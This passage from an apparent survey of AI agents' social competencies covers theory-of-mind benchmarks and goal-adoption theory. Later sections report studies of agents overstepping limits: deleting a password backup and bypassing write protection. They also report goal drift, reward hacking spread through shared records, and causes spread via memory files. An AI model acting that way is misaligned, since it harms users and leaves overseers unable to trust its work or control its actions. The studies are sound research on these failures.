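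Riemer and colleagues do not require the agent to have an explicit model of its opponent, as long as it adapts. This makes the dispute over surface cues somewhat less pressing. A system that relies on cues will fail when they change, and a good functional test can reveal that without determining how the system works internally. The Llama-2 scores are now out of date.

Newer models show a related gap in everyday stories. For *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone doesn't know something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including results for GPT-5 from a later version of the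 paper. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Scores far below 50% in the last column are worse than guessing would produce, because the models tended to judge Mary as though she knew about the mould. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do.

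Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question often helped. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 96.9% of actions correctly and got 84.1% of the judgments right. GPT-4o still got only 42.2% of the judgments right. In most cases, the reminder helped more than a general instruction to think step by step.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) followed this up by testing three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in predicting actions from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. A worked example instead raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model could therefore do much better than it did unaided, but the improvement did not carry over from one task to the other. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6%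 on judgments for the same model unaided, more than twice Saxena and colleagues' baseline. Scores on this benchmark evidently depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

Instead of only asking models to predict what a character will do, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had them control characters in a simulated household, mostly in groups of three. Each character had private information, could enter only some of the rooms and could send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had full information, so failures should mostly reflect difficulty handling differences in what each agent knew. At the end, each agent also answered questions about what the others knew.

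On the hard half of the benchmark, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, while they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap because only the task figure requires three successes. On single attempts, the models completed 3.3% to 8.3% of tasks and answered 31.7% to 63.3% of questions correctly. The gap is still large, but completion rates are low partly because the program that generated the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed to complete. On the standard half, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro also did better on tasks than on questions. An agent may sometimes succeed through a routine, such as passing on whatever it finds, without being able to report who knows what.

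Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or tracking knowledge. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. Other agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room that the partner could not enter. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on breakdowns in multi-agent systems, warns against treating every breakdown as a theory-of-mind failure, because some come from the communication protocol, the tools or the design of the system.

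*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) dropped the household setting and had two models, each with a profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without exchanging messages. Two of the words each suited one player's profession, a third was loosely related to both, and the fourth was a common word related to neither. If only the first player knows the other's profession, the sensible choice for both is the word that suits the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this nearly every time, while most of the other models, which were mainly small and open, did so in about 20–30% of games. The informed player often failed to account for its partner knowing less. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider its partner's knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the scenarios, which may have made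 the intended words easier for it to find.

### Adapting to an opponent's reasoning

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language model can act on a representation of another mind. In the study, people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. A player does best by working out the opponent's level from its moves and reasoning exactly one level higher. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and it did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people and DeepSeek's model did worse.

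In a second game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated the effect of its own choices on the employee. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's. In the model that best fit the choices of both GPT-5 and people, the player considers how its own moves will influence the employer. People had only three or four seconds per move in these games, which may partly explain GPT-5's advantage in the first.

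Most of the other models did poorly in the second game unless the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing. With that instruction, GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 0.37 to 0.56 per round, about the same as people's. This may mean that Riemer and colleagues' gap closes when a model predicts and chooses in the same answer, but DeepSeek's payoff also rose, from 0.36 to 0.50, although its predictions were no better than chance. DeepSeek had shirked almost every time without the instruction, and making a prediction seems to have helped mainly by making it shirk less often.

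GPT-5 thus adapted well to an opponent's reasoning in the games but misjudged what an uninformed shopper would do. This is probably because the games involve little besides predicting the opponent, and the prompt lists every earlier move. In the stories and the household, the agent has to notice for itself that someone else's knowledge matters. The effect of reminders in SimpleToM supports this explanation. The workshop is more like the household. If B was out when C finished the repair, A has to remember this among many other facts when deciding how early to come in.

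## Goal adoption: taking on another agent's goal

Once A knows that B wants the van loaded, A can ignore this, hinder B, or adopt B's goal, which means starting to want the van loaded for B. Goal adoption is the first competency on Adams and colleagues' list.

### A goal that depends on a belief

Castelfranchi defines goal adoption with a short formula:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p))).

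Here x is the adopter, y is the other agent, and p is a state of affairs, such as the van being loaded. The inner part, (BEL x (Goal y p)), means that x believes y has the goal that p. "R-Goal" means a relativised goal, which an agent holds only on some condition. The whole formula means that x has the goal that p because x believes y has it, and only while x believes this.

Two agents can want the same thing without either having adopted the other's goal. A and B might each want the licence renewed for their own reasons. A can also believe that B wants the van loaded without adopting that goal, and use the belief only to predict where B will be at noon. If the belief is false, perhaps because A misread a glance at the van, A can adopt a goal that B never had.

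The idea of a relativised goal comes from work on the logic of intention. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) write (PGOAL x p q) for an agent x's persistent goal that p, subject to a condition q. The agent believes that p is false and wants it to become true. It keeps this goal until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false. In goal adoption, q is the condition that another agent, y, has the goal that p. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) use the same device to derive a preliminary account of commitments between agents.

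Suppose A is loading the van for B. A stops when the van is full, when it finds that the van has a broken axle, or when it hears that B's customer has cancelled. If nobody tells A about the cancellation, it will keep loading, because its goal depends on what it believes B wants, not on what B actually wants. Levesque and colleagues' definition allows A to stop when it hears of the cancellation but does not require it to, since the definition sets only a minimum time for which the goal must last. Castelfranchi's stricter definition has x hold the goal "since and until it is the goal of Y".

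Commitments do not lapse in this way. If C learns that A no longer wants the machine repaired, C drops the adopted goal but still owes A the repair until A releases C from the commitment. C might then finish the job just to keep its promise.

### Motives for adoption

Castelfranchi distinguishes three kinds of goal adoption by their motive. Altruistic adoption serves no further goal of the adopter's, and he considers it rare. In instrumental adoption, the adopter expects a private return, as C does when it repairs the machine for a fee. In cooperative adoption, the agents depend on each other, as the three tenants do over the licence. Castelfranchi treats cooperative adoption separately because the parties share the advantage, though he concedes that it might look like a special case of instrumental adoption.

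An agent can therefore adopt another's goal without being benevolent. Castelfranchi's example is Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. To earn the customer's money, the butcher has to work out what the customer wants and provide it, but may not care about the customer. Someone who watched only the sale could not tell whether the butcher was acting from self-interest or generosity.

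Castelfranchi breaks adoption down into four layers, each of which serves the one above it. For C's repair, they are:

1. a motive, which is to earn the fee;
2. an adoptive goal, which is that A should get a working machine;
3. an adopted goal, which is that the machine should work;
4. an intention, which is to fit a new bearing on Wednesday morning.

The second and third layers differ, because one can be achieved without the other. If C repairs the machine and B then keeps it all week, the machine works but A can't use it. Setbacks also affect the layers differently. If the bearing doesn't fit, C needs only a new intention. If A's customer cancels, the two middle layers lapse, and C can look for another way to earn a fee. If A turns out to be unable to pay, C loses its motive and the layers that depended on it, although A still wants the machine as much as before.

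An agent considering instrumental adoption has to weigh the cost of helping against an uncertain return. Suppose that supplying the parts C wants costs A 6 points, and that a repair in return would be worth 20. If A puts the chance of getting the repair at 0.5, its average gain is

0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4.

If the chance that C does the repair with A's parts is 0.25, A's average gain from handing them over is 0.25 × 20 − 6 = −1, so A does better to keep them. The break-even chance is 0.3. This assumes that C cannot do the repair without A's parts. If C had a 0.2 chance of finding parts elsewhere and doing the repair anyway, A's parts would raise the chance of repair only from 0.2 to 0.5, and A's average gain would be 0.3 × 20 − 6 = 0.

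A might also care about C. If the parts are worth 10 points to C, and A counts each of C's points as 0.2 of its own, A gains 2 points from C's benefit, which turns the loss of 1 into a gain of 1. A tester could therefore learn something about A's motive by making C less reliable and seeing whether A still helps. The tester would also need to know how reliable A thinks C is, because an agent that overrates C's reliability would behave just like one that cares about C.

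An agent that asks another for help sometimes also cares why the other agent helps. Castelfranchi (1999), in *Prescribed mental attitudes in goal-adoption and norm-adoption*, argues that people can agree on what someone should do but quarrel over why they should do it. If A asks B for a lift as a favour and B drives A there but sends a bill, A may feel wronged despite getting the lift. In his view, a norm requires people to acknowledge its authority as well as conform to it.

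### Tools, servers and autonomous agents

C needs a reason to repair the machine, but the van will carry a load without one. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) base a formal account of goal adoption on this difference. A neutral object, such as a cup in an office, has abilities but no goals. When Anne pours tea into the cup, they treat it as a server agent with the goal of holding her tea. A server agent has goals but no motivations, which are lasting drives, such as hunger or greed, that generate new goals.

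Suppose Anne is already using the cup to hold down her papers when Bill wants it for his tea. He can try to use it without disturbing the papers, which would be awkward. He can also ask Anne to release it, or just take it and risk a quarrel. He may have to persuade Anne to let him use the cup, though the cup itself requires no persuasion.

Autonomous agents have their own motivations, so if Anne needs Bill to help her move a table, she has to persuade him. Formally, Bill adopts her goal only if no other set of goals open to him would serve his motivations better. He may also drop the goal later, for example if Anne ends an arrangement that matters to him.

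The cup has no beliefs, so it cannot adopt a goal in Castelfranchi's sense, and Luck and d'Inverno accept that its user only ascribes one to it. Assistants built on language models only partly fit their scheme. They carry out most requests without persuasion, as a server agent would, but they refuse some and have to work out what the user wants. If the other characters in a social test agreed to every request, they would be servers, and the tested agent would never have to persuade anyone. The characters can also respond with something other than yes or no. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) includes agents that keep only the options both sides want.

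### Delegation and levels of help

Goal delegation describes the same relation from the side of the agent whose goal it is. That agent relies on another to achieve the goal. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) calls delegation weak when there is no agreement or influence. If B always unlocks the workshop at eight and A plans its morning around that, A has weakly delegated the unlocking to B, possibly without B ever knowing. Strict delegation requires an agreement in which one agent relies on the other, who knowingly adopts the task.

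The task may be closed, with every step specified ("take out these four bolts and fit this bearing"), or open, with only the result specified ("get the machine running by Wednesday"). Clients often have to leave a task open because they lack knowledge that only the helper will have once it starts work. For example, C may not know what is wrong until it has taken the machine apart. But the more a helper decides for itself, the more likely it is to do something the client didn't expect.

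Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels at which a helper can take up a task. In the table, A has given C a spare bearing and asked C to fit it so that the machine will run.

| Level | What the helper does | What C might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Fit the spare bearing |
| Overhelp | More than the client asked, within the client's plan | Fit it and also replace a worn belt |
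| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different plan | Find that the spare is the wrong size and fit another |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Fit another bearing and replace the belt |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, in place of the task | Leave the machine off because its safety guard has cracked |

To help better, a helper needs to know more about the client's wider plan, and even a willing helper can cause trouble. Replacing the belt might stop the machine during B's turn, which C could have avoided by asking about the timetable. A might know that the new belt will not work, or might object that the belt was none of C's business. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to end quickly, because the helper means well and the client usually welcomes initiative. They think serious conflicts are more likely in organisations,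 because roles limit what each member may decide.

Cantucci and Falcone (2023), in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, apply these levels to robots. A museum visitor wearing health sensors asks a robot for the room with a famous Picasso. The robot might recommend Michelangelo's room instead because the Picasso is crowded and the visitor likes the Italian Renaissance. It might also suggest a break at the bar because the visitor's blood sugar is low, or call an ambulance because of a dangerous heart rhythm. The visitor may not understand the change of plan, may suspect the robot of serving someone else's interests, may dislike the new plan, or may deny that the robot has any right to interfere. Cantucci and Falcone want the robot to explain its reasons, which should help if the visitor is confused or suspicious. It would do less for a visitor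 who understands the reasons and still wants to see the Picasso. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how common each reaction would be.

### Serving an uncertain goal

To choose sensibly among these levels, C has to know what A is trying to achieve, but often it will have only a guess. An assistance game models this problem mathematically. A person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows the details that determine it. While trying to help, the assistant has to infer those details from what the person does, much as an observer infers a goal by Bayes' rule. In a coding task, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the details could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

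Suppose B wants the machine set up either for cutting or for drilling. The right set-up is worth 10 points, the wrong one costs 5, and interrupting B to ask costs 1. If the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 chance that B wants cutting, setting up for cutting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5,

while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. It should ask. At a chance of 0.95, acting at once is worth 9.25, so the question is no longer worth B's time. The change comes at about 0.93. Nobody has to give the assistant a separate rule about when to ask, because the value of a question follows from its uncertainty and from the cost of a mistake.

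Earlier researchers studied such games under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", mostly in small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* extends the approach to a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is closer to the variety of things people want. Because the reward is shared, the assistant has no competing goal of its own, so the model covers how to serve a goal but not whether to adopt it.

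### Finding out what a request leaves unsaid

Several experiments from 2026 test whether language-model agents work out what a person needs beyond the words of the request. In the simplest case, the person states the goal but not the information needed to reach it. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but can't supply the order number or remember which email address was used. One agent asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. A better agent used the name and ZIP code to look up the account, found the order there, and searched for size-8 boots in the material listed in the order.

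Levy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proactivity. Horizontal proactivity pursues a need that is already apparent, such as finding the account, while vertical proactivity pursues a need that appears only after an earlier discovery, such as finding the right boots once the order is known. To train a small model to do both, they paused a run, tried eight different questions, let each run continue, and taught the model to prefer the question that led to more of the required evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several lookups in a row, training raised the share of evidence the model found from 78% to 90% when it asked the same number of questions. Without further training, the model also more than doubled the share of retail tasks it completed with a simulated customer.

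The gain in evidence hardly improved the final answers, however. Their overlap with the correct answers on MuSiQue rose only from 41.1% to 43.6% when each model decided for itself when to stop. Two human raters apparently found initiative easier to recognise than to rank. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a question reached an unstated need, but only 68% on which of two questions was better.

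Goal adoption is harder when the person has only hinted at a need. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 198 conversations with simulated users. In one, a user who has finished preparing for an event installation mentions loading the car after work the next day. A proactive model suggests loading it in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first, instead of just politely wishing the user a safe drive.

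The models did much better early in a conversation than after the user had signalled that the task was complete. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the early tests, which required it to infer a need from a single detail, but only 17.0% of the late ones. GPT-5.5 did best on the late tests, passing 37.2%, while 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Scores on the late tests were only loosely related to scores on standard benchmarks.

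By then the user has achieved the original goal, so a model that offers more has to adopt a new one that nobody has mentioned. The low scores may reflect default behaviour more than inability. When Harfi and colleagues showed a model the scoring criteria, human raters preferred its new replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. This is fair evidence that people like such suggestions in writing. But a tip about packing a car is easy to ignore, so the result may not extend to agents that act on their guesses.

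More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's guess about what a user wants. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses records of real computer use, includes a case in which someone had several browser tabs open and needed no help. A model got this right when it answered directly. When prompted to reason step by step, it invented a possible problem, information overload, and predicted that the user needed help finding something. This is a single case, but it shows how plausible reasoning can lead a model to adopt a goal that the user does not have.

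### Doing too much

An agent with access to files can do damage by helping too much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one looked old but held the only backup of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but three of the four agents deleted the backup.

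Qu and colleagues then built 500 harmless requests of this kind and ran them about 7,500 times. They first stated in each prompt what the agent was allowed to touch. On a set of paired tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code never went beyond its permission when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. A test that spells out the limits therefore measures whether an agent can follow them, but not whether it can infer them.

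The software around the model made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. Asking for permission is a fairly effective remedy even when the underlying model is unchanged, though it takes up the user's time. These rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because Qu and colleagues included only tasks that separated cautious from overeager behaviour. *SNARE* (2026) goes further by adapting its scenarios to draw out overeager actions.

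For a more natural setting, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real coding sessions partway and had a language model continue them in the user's place for up to three exchanges. Another model could not reliably tell the continuations from the real sessions. In one set of 100 sessions, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested.

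Here the agent makes its mistake before it starts helping, by assuming the user has a goal they have not expressed. Some users who ask why their code is slow would be glad to have it fixed, but others want to understand the problem first or have reasons to leave the code alone. The three models' average scores for overeagerness were low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score.

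A misread request cannot explain all of Lim and Neo's findings. In another set of sessions, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected, and all three models sometimes bypassed the protection. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely. Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions, although it no longer had to infer what the user would allow.

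## What social interaction does to an agent's own goals

Helping B or C leaves A less time for its own order. Adams and colleagues wanted social scenarios also to represent such possible consequences for the agent's own goals. That assumes an AI agent has goals of its own, which is not obvious when someone else wrote its instructions.

### Where an agent's goals come from

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy, which is choosing the means to a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is having ends of one's own. If A's owner tells it to finish the order by Friday and leaves the schedule to A, A has executive autonomy. To have motivational autonomy, A would also need to want something for reasons that did not come from its owner. In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012),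 Castelfranchi adds that an agent's autonomy is always from someone and about something. For example, A might be free of its owner's control in planning but not in spending.

Most deployed agents get their goals from a principal, the person or organisation they act for. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that a designer writes into an agent, which leave it no choice, from goals that it adopts because of an order or a norm. An agent can disobey an order, so it needs a motive to obey. Other goals come from learning or from reasoning about the means to an end. Language-model agents combine several of these sources. The task comes as an order in a prompt, the tendency to obey or refuse comes from training, and the agent works out the intermediate steps itself.

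An agent can meet the roadmap's requirement without motivational autonomy. A can work out that B's plans will delay the order whether A wants the order finished for itself or for its owner. Human employees also get most of their working goals from an employer, though they have others, such as being paid and getting home on time. If A has no such goals of its own, only its owner is worse off when A gives way to B.

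### Interference

Other agents can affect A's goal without meaning to or communicating with A. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2019) point out in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* that the mere presence of another system in a shared world can interfere with what an agent is trying to achieve. If B changes the machine's settings for its own job, A loses twenty minutes changing them back, but A saves some time if B leaves the machine warmed up.

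*Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* distinguishes several ways an agent, A, can coordinate with another agent, B, that uses the same machine. A can react by resetting the machine each time, or anticipate by booking the slot before B's. A can adjust alone, or both agents can adjust. A can also coordinate only for its own benefit or to help B as well.

Sharing a workshop stops A from running the machine whenever it likes, but without the others A might have no machine at all. More generally, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argue in *Founding Autonomy* that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also give it powers and resources that increase it. In all these cases A's goals stay the same, and only the difficulty of achieving them changes.

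### Crowding out

Two goals can conflict because one logically rules out the other, as when A wants the machine on all night and B wants it off. Castelfranchi separates this from conflicts caused by a scarce resource. Suppose A has eight working hours left before its deadline. Its order needs five, it has promised C two hours of help, and B now asks for three. A could do any two of these jobs, but all three would take ten hours.

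| A's choice | Hours for the order, C and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse B | 5, 2, 0 | A keeps its promise and its deadline |
| Offer B one hour | 5, 2, 1 | B gets a third of the help it wanted |
| Ask C for a release, then help B | 5, 0, 3 | No broken promise, if C agrees |
| Help B without asking C | 5, 0, 3 | A violates its commitment to C |
| Cut its own order short | 3, 2, 3 | The order is two hours from finished at the deadline |

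Whether A refuses B or lets C down, two of the three jobs get done, but A has already promised C the two hours and has not yet promised B anything. If A says yes to B before adding up the hours, it will have to renegotiate or break one of its promises. An agent can therefore avoid some conflicts between commitments by checking its existing promises before making a new one.

Whether a compromise helps depends on the goal. Castelfranchi notes that an agent can partly achieve some goals, while others are all or nothing. One hour of help is useful if B wants boxes loaded into the van, but not if B needs someone to hold a part in place for the full three hours. In his 2012 commentary, he adds that resources are only means, so a conflict over hours is a choice between goals. A has to decide how much B's request matters compared with the promise to C.

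### Goal drift

Other agents can change A's goals, in addition to affecting whether A achieves them through interference and crowding out. Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, extended a standard model of beliefs, desires and intentions to show how roles and relationships affect an agent's mental states. Recent experiments test for such changes in language models.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions to pursue either profit or low carbon emissions. The agent then received emails from stakeholders and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change. Each stock served only one goal, so money invested for one goal was unavailable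 for the other.

Their main measure compares two shares of the budget:

drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure.

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The score cannot fall below zero. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make a profit. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably. Pressure was most effective when it appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

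Another version told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer period of pursuing profit, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted at all. Agents more often failed to sell their old stocks than bought the wrong new ones. To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, which caused little drift. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift. This suggests that the models drifted because they were continuing a pattern of behaviour, rather than because their instructions were far back in the text, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

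Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All except the older GPT-4o-mini resisted the emails and articles almost completely. But several drifted from the assigned goal when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been running badly. Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a workshop, an agent that replaced one quietly doing B's jobs might read the logbook and keep doing them.

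Some of this drift reflected unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that it should also reinvest money tied up in existing stocks. An agent that leaves old investments alone may have misunderstood its task, but the score would still count this as drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up gradually from steps that each look plausible.

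Models also drift more readily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents rules that favoured one value over another and put arguments for breaking them in code comments. When the rule was to keep personal records in identifiable form, GPT-5 mini never broke it without the comments, but did so almost constantly when they contained arguments for privacy. When the rule protected privacy and the comments contained arguments for more useful data, its behaviour hardly changed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, towards useful data.

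This is evidence that training gives models leanings that their principals did not choose. The experiments covered only three pairs of values in small programs, and some of the comments were strong, such as a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. A human programmer who saw that notice would probably stop and ask. But the agents often changed course because of such comments, even though anyone able to edit the files could have written them.

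### The spread of cheating among agents

The emails in the investment fund contained arguments for a different goal, but agents can also influence each other just by leaving their work where others can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

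Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned its expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

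Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Much of this cheating came from telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among lone agents told this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told.

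Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record, which rules out that the teams that saw cheats had problems that were easier to cheat on. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
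| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. The two studies used different cheats and different versions of the models, so neither supports a general ranking of the companies. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can spread between agents through shared memory and written plans.

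Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

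Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far a single agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% in that later round.

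Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. Seeing honest work fail may also have encouraged some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though none of the code they saw contained a cheat.

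### Changed goals or changed behaviour

Vaid's agents behaved differently after seeing a cheat, but they had not necessarily acquired a new goal. Every agent ran on a released model whose weights, the numbers set by training, stayed fixed. Vaid considers two explanations, which may both be true.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took its acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw one added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it represented cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told outright that cheating was allowed), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is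 only weak support for the explanation.

The other explanation is that agents learned from the record how to pass. Every correct program failed, but a teammate's cheat gave an agent an example of code that passed. This would explain why agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

If agents had come to want to cheat, they should also have cheated on new problems. This partly happened within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

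The agents therefore seem to have changed mostly how they pursued their goal. Many may have been trying to get their work accepted from the start, since lone agents cheated so often once they knew how acceptance worked. Their principal wanted correct code, and acceptance was meant to indicate it. Because the test was faulty, work could be accepted without being correct, and agents could learn how to do this from the record. A better experiment for finding out whether the goal had changed would make cheating pointless, for example by accepting honest code as well, and check whether agents still cheated.

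A group can also make agents act against leanings that remain unchanged. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of everyone else in its group and asked it to choose between two positions. The probability that it chose the first position closely followed the formula

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

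Here m is the first position's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the majority's pull, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first position 69% of the time. If 90% of the group hold the second position, this falls to 8%. A group that starts there can remain at about 94% for the second position, even though h is unchanged and still favours the first. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so only the other agents' current opinions kept the majority in place.

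The clearest evidence of agents taking on a new goal comes from open persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) had one agent in a team of programming agents try to spread a cause, such as protecting whales. In one run, the others began planning a whale-recording project and described it in their memory files. In further experiments, the researchers erased all of the agents' context except such files, and the agents still picked up a cause from them and passed it on. The agents took up new work and kept pursuing the cause in later sessions, which fits the ordinary meaning of having a goal much better than copying a trick does.

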